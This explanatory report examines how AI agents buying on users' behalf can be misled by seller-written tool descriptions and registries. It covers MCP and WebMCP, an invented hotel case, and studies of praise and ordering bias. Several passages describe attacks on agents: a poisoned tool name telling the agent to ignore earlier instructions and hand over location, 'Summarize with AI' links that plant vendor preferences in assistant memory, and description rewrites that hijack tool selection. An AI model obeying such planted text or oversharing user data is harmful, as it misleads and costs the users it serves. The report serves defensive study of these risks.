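# How AI agents can check tools and interfaces written by the seller

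## How agents come to rely on tools the seller describes

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on behalf of a user, such as booking a room or renewing a subscription. Agents increasingly do this through tools, which are functions that software offers to them, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. In commerce, the seller, meaning the merchant or service on the other side of the transaction, usually writes these tools. The agent decides what to do with the user's money based on the seller's description of each tool, and it usually cannot see what the tool does. A description can therefore be false, leave things out or favour the seller without the agent noticing.

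Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks outside agents and builds its own. Walmart allows partial access, with its own agent taking over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini. Agent traffic is growing fast from a small base. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise over 45 days. Cheq sells verification of shopping agents, so it has an interest in the number.

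### What happens in a tool call

Google Chrome Labs' demonstration page *WebMCP* contains a small, complete tool. A site takes consultation bookings, and a user has told an agent, "Book me Tuesday at 2pm."

The site first publishes the tool with a name, `bookSlot`, a one-line text, "Reserve a 30-minute consultation," and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of what the tool accepts. `bookSlot` accepts a date, a time, a name and an email address. The name, text and schema make up the tool description. Before calling the tool, the agent can read only this description and any annotations, which are short machine-readable labels that the tool's author attaches. `bookSlot` has one annotation, `readOnlyHint: false`, which means that the tool changes something rather than only looking something up.

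Next, the agent's language model receives the list of tools with the user's request and picks one. Its only information about the tools is what the site has published. Engineers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, made this point in a comment quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, saying that the agent chooses and interprets a tool based on its name and plain-language description.

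The agent then fills in the inputs and sends the call, which runs the site's code. In the demonstration, that code is a single line that passes the inputs to the site's own booking system and returns whatever the system sends back. The agent reads this reply and carries on, perhaps by telling the user that the slot is booked.

In this exchange, the agent's side chooses the tool and supplies the input values. The seller writes everything else, including the reply from which the agent learns whether the call worked. Nobody could tell from the description of `bookSlot` whether the consultation costs money or whether the user can cancel it. `bookSlot` is only a demonstration, but a real shop can publish a description with just as little detail.

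There are still good reasons for websites to offer agents tools. Without them, an agent has to take screenshots or read the page's underlying code and guess which button does what. Google Chrome Labs compares interpreting about 40 page elements with calling three tools. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for its browser, says tools are more reliable because the website declares what an element is for, so the agent no longer has to work it out. For the buyer, this means the agent makes fewer wrong guesses about buttons but relies on the site owner's description of what they do.

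### The protocols, and who writes which part

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created MCP and decided in December 2025 to move its development to a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. According to meeting minutes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2025), which publishes web standards, the move was a response to fears that MCP would not last. MCP specifies only the format of the exchange. The server's operator, such as a hotel chain, writes the tools and runs their code on its own machines, where the agent can't see it.

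WebMCP is a proposed browser interface through which a web page offers tools to an agent. Its draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, has editors from Microsoft and Google. The draft compares a page that uses the interface to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script. The name is slightly misleading. In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), which records a review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group, one reviewer explained that WebMCP borrows MCP's concepts but is not MCP, and that its developers admit this. The agent's user is typically logged in, and the seller's code runs with that login. Although the code is in the page, reading it may not show the browser what a tool does. In the `bookSlot` example, the tool's one line of code only forwards the request to the site's servers, where the booking happens.

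As of early December 2026, WebMCP is a draft in trial use. It is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one, though W3C members have discussed handing it to a formal working group. Chrome has offered it as an origin trial since version 149, which lets a website turn on the unfinished feature for real visitors for a limited period. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) planned for the trial to last through version 156 and for WebMCP to ship in version 157. The unofficial guide *WebMCP*, in a table checked on 5 November, also lists support in the ChatGPT desktop app and a trial in Microsoft Edge. Microsoft's *WebMCP* registration page gave 17 November as the Edge trial's expiry date. Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products by August. Apple's Safari team formally opposes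 it, according to Grigsby (2026) in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*.

The design is still changing. *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several functions that the group removed or moved within a few months. The outside reviews were also unfinished when the group met on 20 August. The minutes of that meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), record no formal response from either the architecture or the privacy reviewers, and a threat model still in draft.

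Checkout protocols cover the payment stage of a purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and a group of retailers and platforms, each set a common format for the checkout, but the merchant still supplies the items, prices and total. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, adds mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised or what the parties agreed at checkout. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lists the threat of a shopping agent approving several checkouts on one mandate, so the designers had to consider a dishonest or hijacked buyer as well as the seller.

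### Why the seller is a special case

Most writing on agent security is about wrongdoing by someone other than the seller. One example is tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions to the agent inside a tool description. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides by a Microsoft engineer, describes a weather tool whose name contains an order to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the user's location.

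The typical poisoner of tool descriptions is someone outside the transaction, so the natural defence is to keep outsiders out. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises people who build agents to limit them to websites relevant to the task, and to scan tool descriptions with a classifier trained to recognise an attacker's instructions. It also counts websites themselves among the possible poisoners, which means a seller could be one. Neither measure does much when a hotel's tool description omits a late fee. The hotel's website is relevant to the task if the user wants to stay there, and the omission leaves no instruction for the classifier to find.

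Unlike other parties, the seller is one the agent cannot refuse to deal with. A hotel needs the guest's name, dates and payment. Huang assumes that an agent may inherit the user's identity from the browser and may hold browsing history and even payment details, so the seller can use its tool to request information from an agent that knows a great deal about the customer. Giving a card number to a stranger would plainly be a failure, but the agent's job includes giving one to the hotel, so the check has to cover how much the agent hands over, for what and on which terms.

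The seller also gains from some of the agent's mistakes. A hotel will soon notice and fix a tool that makes agents give up before paying, but it has far less reason to fix one that makes them pay too much. A vague name or a fee disclosed late is probably often just sloppy design, but the agent can't tell whether it was deliberate, and the user loses money either way.

### Misleading, incomplete, self-serving

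A tool description is misleading when it leads the agent to believe something false about what the tool does, whether the seller lies or leaves an ambiguity unresolved. The best-known example in the W3C discussions is Huang's, in which a shopping site offers a tool named `finalizeCart`. The name could mean that the tool lets the user review the cart or that it completes the purchase. If the user only wanted to review the cart and the agent bought the goods, one could blame the agent for failing to infer the meaning, or blame the site and demand that it test its names on different agents and in different languages. The site can reply that the name was good and the agent misread it. An annotation could help settle the matter, but each site decides which actions to label as dangerous, as the industry group MACH Alliance points out.

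Huang writes in a footnote to the slide that this is not really a security concern. That is right in the narrow sense that nobody has broken into anything, but it leaves nobody responsible for the case. Huang closes by asking where the responsibilities of WebMCP's design end and those of the agents begin, and a buyer whose card has just been charged for a cart may reasonably want an answer.

The WebMCP specification states that there is "no guarantee that the WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." In a comment to W3C's security group, Jones (2025) called this the core of the problem, gave the hypothetical example of an agent ordering goods from Amazon on Jones's credit card, and asked for a separate layer that would test declared intent against results. WebKit's engineers quoted nearly the same words from the specification in June 2026. It is hard to see how the specification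 could offer a stronger assurance, because a browser can check that a call has the right format but not what a company's servers do with it afterwards.

People disagree about whether this makes WebMCP worse than the existing web. At a W3C TAG meeting in August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google, one of WebMCP's main contacts, argued that agents already misjudge ordinary web forms and that the problem should be fixed in a different layer from WebMCP. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, replied that adding the feature to the web before solving such problems would make the situation worse. Farolino has a point about agents in general, but he overlooks a difference that matters for purchases. Human customers also read ordinary pages, and some complain when a price is wrong, but hardly anyone except an agent reads a tool description.

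An incomplete interface contains nothing false but leaves out something the user needs. It may omit a fact, such as a fee, or a side effect, which is anything a tool changes, spends or sends beyond returning its answer. It may also omit a whole tool. TinyFish's *The Honest Version We Built for Machines*, an essay from a company that builds web agents, describes a booking site that offers agents `searchRooms` but not `addResortFee`. WebMCP is voluntary, so a site decides which functions to expose. The essay is more hopeful about the tools a site does declare, because it says these must behave as described. Given the sentence that Jones quoted, this "must" can only be a rule of good conduct, because nothing in WebMCP enforces it.

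An interface is self-serving when its design benefits the seller at the user's expense, even if every word in it is accurate. Huang describes two tools for buying a dress. One asks for size and price, which a shop needs in order to show suitable dresses. The other also asks for age, location and whether the customer is pregnant. An obliging agent that knows the answers will fill them in, and the shop can build a profile of a visitor who never agreed to it. The second tool's schema is open about what it collects, so the sign of a problem is the mismatch between the questions and the task. To notice that mismatch, an agent needs some idea of what selling a dress requires.

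These faults overlap in practice, and a single late fee can involve all of them, but distinguishing them is useful because each calls for a different check. An agent can catch a false statement by comparing it with what the tool does. An omission gives the agent no statement to compare, so it has to know what information should be there. To catch a slanted design, the agent has to ask whose interest a given input or default serves.

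### A hotel with three tools

The following hotel is invented, as are its tools and prices. A user asks an agent to book a double room for three nights at a good price. The hotel's website offers these tools:

| Tool | Hotel's description | Reply to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| `search_rooms` | Find available rooms and nightly rates. | Double room, $120 a night |
| `select_room` | Choose a room for the guest's dates. | Double room, three nights, $360 |
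| `book_room` | Complete the reservation. | Reservation complete. Charge: $435, including a mandatory fee of $25 a night |

The fee adds $75 over three nights, so the total is 3 × ($120 + $25) = $435, about 21 per cent more than the $360 the agent had seen. The fee appears only in the last reply. Suppose a second hotel nearby charges $135 a night with no fees, or $405 for the stay. An agent that compares the advertised rates picks the first hotel, and its user pays $30 more than necessary.

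The list also has no tool for cancelling, so the agent cannot tell from it whether the hotel refuses cancellations or only handles them by telephone.

The hotel can defend each statement in its interface, since the room does cost $120 a night and `book_room` does complete the reservation. On a strict reading, the interface is incomplete and presents its figures in an order that serves the hotel, but it is not false. If the reply from `select_room` gave $360 as the "total", the interface would also be misleading. This distinction matters less to the user than the timing, because `book_room` charges the card before it returns the figure of $435.

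## The ways a seller's interface can mislead

The hotel can defend each of its statements, but its guest still pays $75 more than expected. Checking whether a seller's statements are true is therefore not enough. An agent, or the person who builds it, needs a list of more specific faults to look for.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of thousands of MCP tools with the tools' code and found a mismatch in about one tool in ten. They call this description-code inconsistency and define it without regard to motive, so it covers both deliberate lies and descriptions that nobody updated when the code changed.

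### When a description and its code disagree

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is the tool description and C is the code. They separate a tool's functions, meaning the job it does, from its side effects. Φ_claim stands for the functions that someone reading the description would expect, and Φ_act for those the code performs. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act stand for the declared and the actual side effects. A tool is inconsistent if

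(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A seller's interface can mislead if the tool's functions differ from those the seller claims, or if the tool has an effect the seller did not declare.

The test is stricter about functions than about effects. A tool's functions must match its author's claims exactly, so it fails if it does more or less than claimed. Its effects only have to stay within what the author has declared, so a shop that warns of a possible card charge and then charges nothing passes. This is reasonable, since buyers rarely mind an unused warning, but sellers can easily exploit it by declaring too much. A seller who wrote that a tool "may charge, store, share or change anything" would pass the effects test whatever the tool did, and the agent would learn nothing from the result.

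The definition divides into seven subtypes. In the last three rows of the table, e is an effect that occurs but isn't declared (e ∈ Ψ_act ∖ Ψ_claim). The examples are invented.

| Subtype | Condition | Example from commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | A tool for searching a shop's own stock also searches outside sellers and mixes their goods into the results. |
| Overclaimed function | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | A tool for comparing "all airlines" searches three partner airlines. |
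| Misclaimed function | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ | A tool for pausing a subscription renews it for a year. |
| Ambiguous function | No single Φ_claim | "Manage the membership" could mean join, renew or cancel. |
| Resource overconsumption | cost(e) > τ, a chosen threshold | A stock check returns the shop's whole catalogue, and the user pays for the agent to read it. |
| State mutation | e makes a lasting change | A tool for getting an insurance quote also saves the user's card for later purchases. |
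| Data leakage | e sends sensitive data to an outside recipient | A delivery-cost calculator passes the user's address to an advertising company. |

Overclaiming was the most common subtype in the sample. Its commercial appeal is also the most obvious, because an agent that compares descriptions may choose a site that falsely claims to search every airline over one that honestly says it searches three.

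The subtypes miss some cases that the general formula catches. Suppose a travel site says its tool finds fares and holds them for a day, but the tool finds fares, holds nothing and adds a quote for car hire. The claimed and actual functions overlap and neither set contains the other, so the tool is inconsistent but doesn't meet the condition for any subtype. It makes sense to record it as both overclaimed and undeclared. Ambiguity is a separate problem, because a vague name such as Huang's `finalizeCart` doesn't define a set of claimed functions, which leaves nothing to compare the code with. An agent can still treat the vagueness as a fault and ask what the tool does before calling it.

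Some real tools in the study are odder than the invented ones. One offered local weather forecasts but fetched exchange rates. Another, described as "Process some data," only inserted two values into a fixed sentence. A PDF converter was presented as working on local files, but its code uploaded each file to an outside service.

### The approval step that did not exist

The case closest to a purchase is a tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange, a trading platform. According to its description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution." The code had no such prompt and sent the order to the exchange immediately. Shi and colleagues found this defect by comparing the description with the code. They did not report that any trader lost money.

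This false sentence could do more harm than saying nothing about approval. An agent that knew of no approval step might check with its user before trading, but the description would give it a reason not to, because it would expect the tool to ask and a second prompt would only annoy the user. Similarly, the author of a tool for a salaries database described it as executing queries "safely", but the code ran any command it received and saved the result. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of a claimed safeguard, such as free cancellation or no charge before arrival, than of a claimed feature, and should keep its own confirmation step even if the seller claims to have one.

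Shi and colleagues classify the exchange tool as both an overclaimed function and an undeclared state mutation. The first label clearly fits, since the tool lacked a step that its author had advertised. The second is more debatable, because the author disclosed in the description that the tool submits orders and concealed only that nobody would get a chance to stop one.

### Faults in a description that is true

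The definition compares each tool's description with its code. An interface can pass this comparison on every tool and still work against the buyer.

Slanted wording is the mildest way an interface can mislead. A hotel might call its non-refundable rate "Smart Choice" and its refundable rate "Standard", and neither name is factually false. Default values can also be slanted. If `book_room` had a travel insurance input that defaulted to "yes", an agent could see this in the schema, but it would buy the insurance if it left the default unchanged. The equivalent on an ordinary web page is a pre-ticked box, a familiar dark pattern (an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make).

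A missing option is harder to notice because nothing in the definition points to it. A magazine may offer an accurately described `subscribe` tool but no `unsubscribe` tool. An option can also be missing within a tool, such as when a payment input accepts only "annual" although the magazine's website also sells monthly subscriptions.

Another such fault is an input field that asks for more personal data than the task needs, such as the questions about age and pregnancy in Huang's dress-shop example. Huang based the example on a scene in WebMCP's explanatory document, in which the user never states a dress size. The agent supplies it from stored personal information and may convert it to European sizing. WebMCP's designers presented this as a convenience, but the shop in Huang's example exploits the agent's readiness to fill in personal details.

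Under the formal definition the dress tool is consistent, since the schema is part of the description and lists every field. Security researchers still count such fields as a fault. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 threats to systems that use MCP, including tools that request broader access than they need, such as through inputs outside the scope of their task. They kept a threat on the list only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. They group this threat with access-control problems, for which they recommend rules enforced by software, so that the outcome does not depend on the model's judgement.

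A rule against requesting excessive data is difficult to write because whether a field is excessive depends on what is being sold and when the seller asks. A shop needs the customer's age to sell wine but not to sell a dress. A hotel needs the guest's name to make a booking but not to list its rooms. A workable test is to ask, for each field, which step of the user's task would fail if the agent left it blank. This would reduce disputes but not end them, since a maternity shop could still defend asking whether a customer is pregnant.

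Trimming the form does not prevent oversharing that is the agent's own fault. *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, from the browser company Brave, describes how agents reveal more than a task requires even when nobody tries to extract it. It classifies this oversharing by whether the disclosure is explicit or implicit and whether it happens through content or behaviour. An agent might type "dress for a pregnant woman of 34" into a plain search box, or reveal the same facts through the pages it opens.

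### Airline screens that favoured their owners

Sellers were slanting displays of accurate information long before the web. From the mid-1970s several large US airlines built computerised reservation systems and put terminals in travel agents' offices. Each system listed rivals' flights as well as the owner's, because agents had little use for a single airline's timetable. By the mid-1980s these systems handled 57 per cent of all airline ticket sales by revenue, according to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a US Seventh Circuit appeals court opinion on the rules that followed. American Airlines and United owned the two largest systems.

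The screens listed available flights with their fares, times and seats, and the owners sorted the list in their own favour. The court gave the example of a customer who wants to leave Denver for New York at about noon. Frontier has a non-stop flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute "penalty" to its competitor's flights, so it treats Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists it below United's.

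All the flight times on the screen were correct, and the court thought that a moderately alert travel agent would not be fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and the owners used several such devices that could push a more convenient rival flight onto the next screen, which the travel agent saw only after pressing a button. The advantage looked small to the judges, but they accepted that it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra passenger revenue.

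According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, airlines that listed their own flights first in their booking systems led travel agents to book more of them. GAO judged the evidence too thin to estimate how many more. A 1983 analysis for United estimated that its revenue would be 13 per cent higher if a travel agent used its system rather than a rival airline's, but biased listings were only one possible reason for the difference.

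United also came close to misleading travel agents by omitting options. Two airlines would sometimes coordinate connecting flights and list both under the larger airline's name. United called this deceptive and announced that it would delete such connections from its system. Travel agents would then have seen a list with nothing false in it and no sign that some routes were missing.

Officials learned of the bias through complaints made to Congress by travel agents and by airlines that owned no system. In 1982 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, began investigating with the Justice Department. The Board's final rule of 27 July 1984 banned biased displays, except against certain foreign airlines, and a separate rule banned the deletions. The display rule took effect that November. Competitors soon alleged that the bias continued, and GAO did not examine how well the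 government was enforcing the rule. The Federal Register (2004) published the decision to deregulate the systems, after twenty years of rules.

Travel agents had trouble catching the bias themselves because few had a second system to compare the screen with. An AI agent can catch it more easily because it can send the same query to several sellers with little effort.

### Tokens that buyers could not sell

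Sellers of crypto tokens followed a standard interface but hid deceptive code behind it. A token on the Ethereum blockchain is a small program, called a smart contract, that records who owns how much. The ERC-20 standard prescribes the functions this program must offer, such as `transfer`, which moves tokens from one owner to another. It does not prescribe what the code must do when someone calls those functions. MCP likewise lets sellers decide what the code behind a tool does.

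When a token follows the standard, buyers have reason to expect that they can sell it. In *TrapHunter*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the Squid Game token, whose contract stopped ordinary holders from selling but let the developer sell. Losses exceeded $3.3 million. In another fraudulent token, they found the block on sales in a function named `calculateFeesBeforeSend`. The only fee it ever returned was zero, and its real purpose was to cancel sales once the owner had switched on a hidden setting.

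Huynh, Dau and colleagues (2023), in *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams*, identified 11,943 tokens designed to trap buyers on a single version of Uniswap, a large token exchange. In one of them, AquaDrops, only the creator could sell, and anyone else who tried received the message "something went wrong". Other creators labelled a blacklist of buyers as a list of trading bots, or left the error message blank. Some tokens became traps only after people had bought them. One creator raised the selling fee from 7 per cent to 105 per cent, so that a sale returned nothing.

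*Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) followed 83 Telegram channels to find out how such tokens reach their victims. The organisers told subscribers to buy a certain token together and profit as its price rose. In 2,629 of 3,677 such operations, or 71.5 per cent, ordinary buyers could not sell the token or would have lost nearly all their money trading it. That percentage applies only to tokens promoted this way. The organisers made over $7 million.

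One operation, on 11 October 2022, used a token called VAULT. Its creator gave four other addresses the right to trade it, then bought and sold it 30 times in small amounts, apparently to make it look active and easy to sell. After the channel announced the token at 14:00, 33 addresses spent about $1,589 on it and received no tokens. The approved addresses then made large purchases and sold everything about 15 minutes later. The channel's administrator posted a chart advertising a gain of 2,000 per cent and deleted the token's address from the announcement, which made the claim hard to check.

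The researchers' first clue was that 159,831 addresses had bought during the operations but only 73,693 had sold. They then wrote a program that copied the state of the blockchain at the time of each announcement, bought the token in the copy and tried to sell it. For 191 tokens, an immediate sale succeeded but a sale up to ten seconds later failed, so testing only an immediate sale would have been misleading.

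Unlike a blockchain, most other systems don't make their programs and current state public, so a hotel guest can't copy the booking system and test a stay in it. But where these frauds were hidden matters for ordinary purchases too. Buyers could purchase most of these tokens normally, and the trouble began only when they tried to sell. For a hotel or a subscription, the equivalent step is cancelling or asking for a refund, and an agent that checks only the steps up to payment will miss it.

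### Buttons that did more than summarise

Microsoft (2026) found that legitimate businesses, not only swindlers, put hidden functions behind innocent labels. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that had appeared in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant self-promotion in an assistant's memory. In its summary, Microsoft writes "over 50" prompts and counts 14 industries.

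The companies offered readers a button with a label such as "Summarize with AI". It opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source for citations or the go-to source for finance. The most aggressive requests contained whole passages of marketing copy. One of the companies was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made software whose makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

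Anyone could have read these instructions by holding the pointer over the button, because they were in the link itself. Microsoft advises organisations to search their email for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which should work until companies choose other words.

It is less certain how well the prompts worked. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and it notes that the prompts' effect differed between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred. Microsoft also describes a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor because of a poisoned recommendation, but this example is invented. The report is therefore good evidence that ordinary companies will try this, but only weak evidence that their attempts have affected what anyone bought.

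The same list describes the buttons well, although they are not strictly tools, since a person clicks them. Summarising is the declared function, the request to remember is an undeclared one, and a new entry in the assistant's memory is a state mutation. The entry would remain after the visit, so if the assistant later went shopping, it would start with a preference it had no reason to question. Nothing in the tool descriptions it then read would reveal where the preference came from.

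### Where the hotel's faults belong

The hotel's interface contains four faults, and comparing each tool's description with its code would expose only two of them.

| Fault | Place in the list | Exposed by comparing description and code? |
|---|---|---|
| `book_room` charges the card, and its description mentions no charge | Undeclared side effect (state mutation) | Yes |
| "Choose a room" in `select_room` could mean that the hotel holds the room or only notes the choice | Ambiguous function | Yes, as vagueness |
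| The first two replies leave out the $25 nightly fee | True but slanted presentation | No |
| The hotel offers no cancellation tool | Missing option | No |

Many hotels take payment on arrival, so even if the hotel argues that completing a reservation obviously includes paying for it, the agent can't assume this. An agent that did expect a charge would still have expected $360, the only total it had seen for the stay.

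The hotel does not ask for excessive data if it requests only the guest's name, dates and payment details, and waits until `book_room` to request the card number. If `search_rooms` required a card number, that would be a fifth fault.

The fee is the fault that costs the guest money, and also the one most likely to be missed by an audit that checks each tool separately. `search_rooms` does find rooms and nightly rates, and `select_room` does let the agent choose one. An auditor would notice the problem only by reading the replies in order and asking why $360 has become $435.

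## Choosing between tools that sellers advertise

A hotel's tools can mislead an agent only after the agent picks them. Agents often find tools in a registry, a directory where providers list their tools. Each provider writes its own listing, which both describes the tool and advertises it. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much the advertising affects what agents pick. They keep the tools or products equal, change only the wording or the order, and count the agent's choices.

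### What praise does to the choice

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave a model one request and two tool listings and required it to call exactly one of the tools. Both listings contained the same plain description of what the tool does. Wang then added praise or a checkable specification, such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km", to one of them and used neutral filler to even out the lengths. The praise was of four kinds: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity, endorsement by unnamed experts, and promises of good results ("Leave your users delighted"). Wang confirmed with a script that no praise phrase contained a number, a unit or a word describing a capability. Wang also tested every pair in both orders so that position in the list would not favor either tool.

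The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. When Wang used all four kinds of praise for one tool, the share of tests in which nano picked it rose from 53 to 96 per cent, and mini's share rose from 47 to 90 per cent, about 43 points each. A single superlative added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, while a promise of good results added only about 5. The checkable specification added about as much as one superlative, so honest sellers gained no extra advantage from making a claim that could be proved wrong.

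Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting these data, so the 43-point result is hard to dismiss as a lucky find. But it comes from two small models choosing between two tools, and mini was tested on only three of the eleven kinds of task. Wang also calls the results provisional until independent raters have confirmed that the praise contains no checkable claims. On three more kinds of task that Wang held back until the end, stacked praise added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a clear effect. In an earlier exploratory series, all five models favoured the tool with sales copy over one with a neutral description, from 68 per cent of choices for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The sales copy in that series was also longer and hinted at capabilities, so only the direction of the result is of much use.

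Two studies from 2025 found similar effects with more aggressive wording. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) copied tools and changed only the copies' descriptions. One added sentence called the copy "the most effective function for this purpose" and told models to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the copy correctly in 78.3 per cent of cases and the original in 10.5 per cent. When several edits were combined, models used the copy more than eleven times as often as the original. Even claiming that the copy was "actively maintained" led models to use it four times as often as the original.

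*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the process by having one model rewrite a tool's name and description, check how often a second model picked the tool, and try again for up to ten rounds. Five real services competed for each task, so an even split would have given each 20 per cent. The best rewrites raised the average selection rate to 82 per cent with DeepSeek's chat model but only 34 per cent with Llama 3.1. A seller could copy this method with only usage statistics, and shops already test their web pages in much the same way.

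The effect on ordinary products is less consistent. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products at a time, and had a model rewrite one product's description without inventing features (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was shopping. The share didn't change significantly in three-quarters of the cases, but one mousepad gained 22 points.

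The influence of a phrase can also be measured in money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) took two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 13 per cent. "A popular choice" offset less than 1 per cent, and "Only a few left in stock" less than 2 per cent. The method separates phrases that look equally strong when prices are equal. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the best-seller claim every time and nearly always chose one with a dull factual sentence, but it abandoned the product with the factual sentence when it cost 2 per cent more.

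Buecheler and colleagues tested only headphones and coffee machines. If their best-seller figure also applied to hotels, the phrase would be worth about $15 on a $120 room, which is the whole gap between the advertised rates of the two invented hotels. With Claude Sonnet, the same phrase was worth under 2 per cent of the price. Part of the difference between models comes from how strongly each reacts to price, so the figures can't be used to rank models by how easily the phrase sways them.

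### First in the list and first to reply

When Wang gave nano and mini two identical listings, they picked the first tool about 86 per cent of the time, 72 points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead picked the second tool in 79 per cent of trials. Faghih and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 14 per cent. Their tools' names ended in "1" and "2", though, and Sneh and colleagues later found that such endings alone can change a model's picks, so the numbering may explain part of the gap.

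Position also affected which products the models chose in the mock shop. All three models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The bias remained when the models received a plain data list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did little to reduce it.

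*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for restaurants and contractors and negotiate with the businesses' agents. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their positions in the search results. The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. The first business to send a proposal won 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third almost never won. Sellers would then gain more by responding faster than by lowering their prices. An agent's builder can prevent this by collecting every offer before the model sees any of them.

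Order matters most when the listings give the agent no other reason to choose one tool over another. Wang's 72-point gap fell to zero when one of the tools did not cover the region or language the user needed. The buyer loses nothing if the agent takes the first of two equal tools. But two hotels may look equal in a registry only because one discloses its fee later, and taking the first one listed can then cost the guest $75.

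### Why praise beats numbers more easily than borders

Wang also put the praise on a tool that could not do the job. Neither model ever picked the tool, however lavish the praise, when it covered only the United States and the user asked about Nairobi, or when it lacked the required language. When the fault was a number too small for the task, praise raised the share of trials in which nano picked the useless tool from 16 to 51 per cent, and mini's share from zero to 21 per cent. Wang split the results this way only after seeing them, so the contrast needs a fresh test. However, the exploratory series shows the same pattern in three other comparisons, with DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and mini.

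A likely reason is that checking a geographic limit needs no calculation. "United States only" directly contradicts "Nairobi". With a numerical limit, the model has to identify the relevant figure in the request, find the matching limit, convert the units and compare. Each step can fail. A tool that falls short on a number may also still look partly useful. For example, a search tool that returns five results when the user wants fifteen still returns something, so praise can seem to compensate for the shortfall.

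The results for single tasks mostly fit this account. With stacked praise, nano chose the wrong tool in these shares of trials:

| Task | The tool's limit | Wrong picks by nano |
|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 50% |
| Invite 40 people to a meeting | 5 people | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 20% |
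| Analyse 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 rows | 13% |

Even without praise, nano got the file task wrong half the time. The rival tool that could do the job had a limit of 2 GB, so the model had to compare gigabytes with megabytes. Difficulty comparing numbers explains the meeting task less well, since both numbers count people and the shortfall is large. Wang admits that six tasks are too few to settle the cause. Still, small differences in numbers troubled shopping models when nothing was praised. When Allouah and colleagues offered GPT-4o products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, it failed to choose the better one 72 per cent of the time.

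For hotels, this means an agent will probably notice that a hotel is in the wrong city. It is more likely to overlook a cancellation deadline that is a day too early, or a price per person that it should have doubled.

### Do newer models resist?

Newer models generally resist misleading advertising better, but how much better depends on the test. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, some restaurants advertised fake awards, invented reviews or alarming claims about their rivals' hygiene. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to those restaurants. GPT-4.1 also resisted well there, but in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, one boastful sentence made it use a tool seven times as often. The results probably differ because agents in the simulated market could ask restaurants about dishes and prices, whereas the competing tools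 in the other experiment differed only in their wording. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that even highly capable models, including DeepSeek-R1, could miss the best option when a worse one included invented phrases that appealed to their biases.

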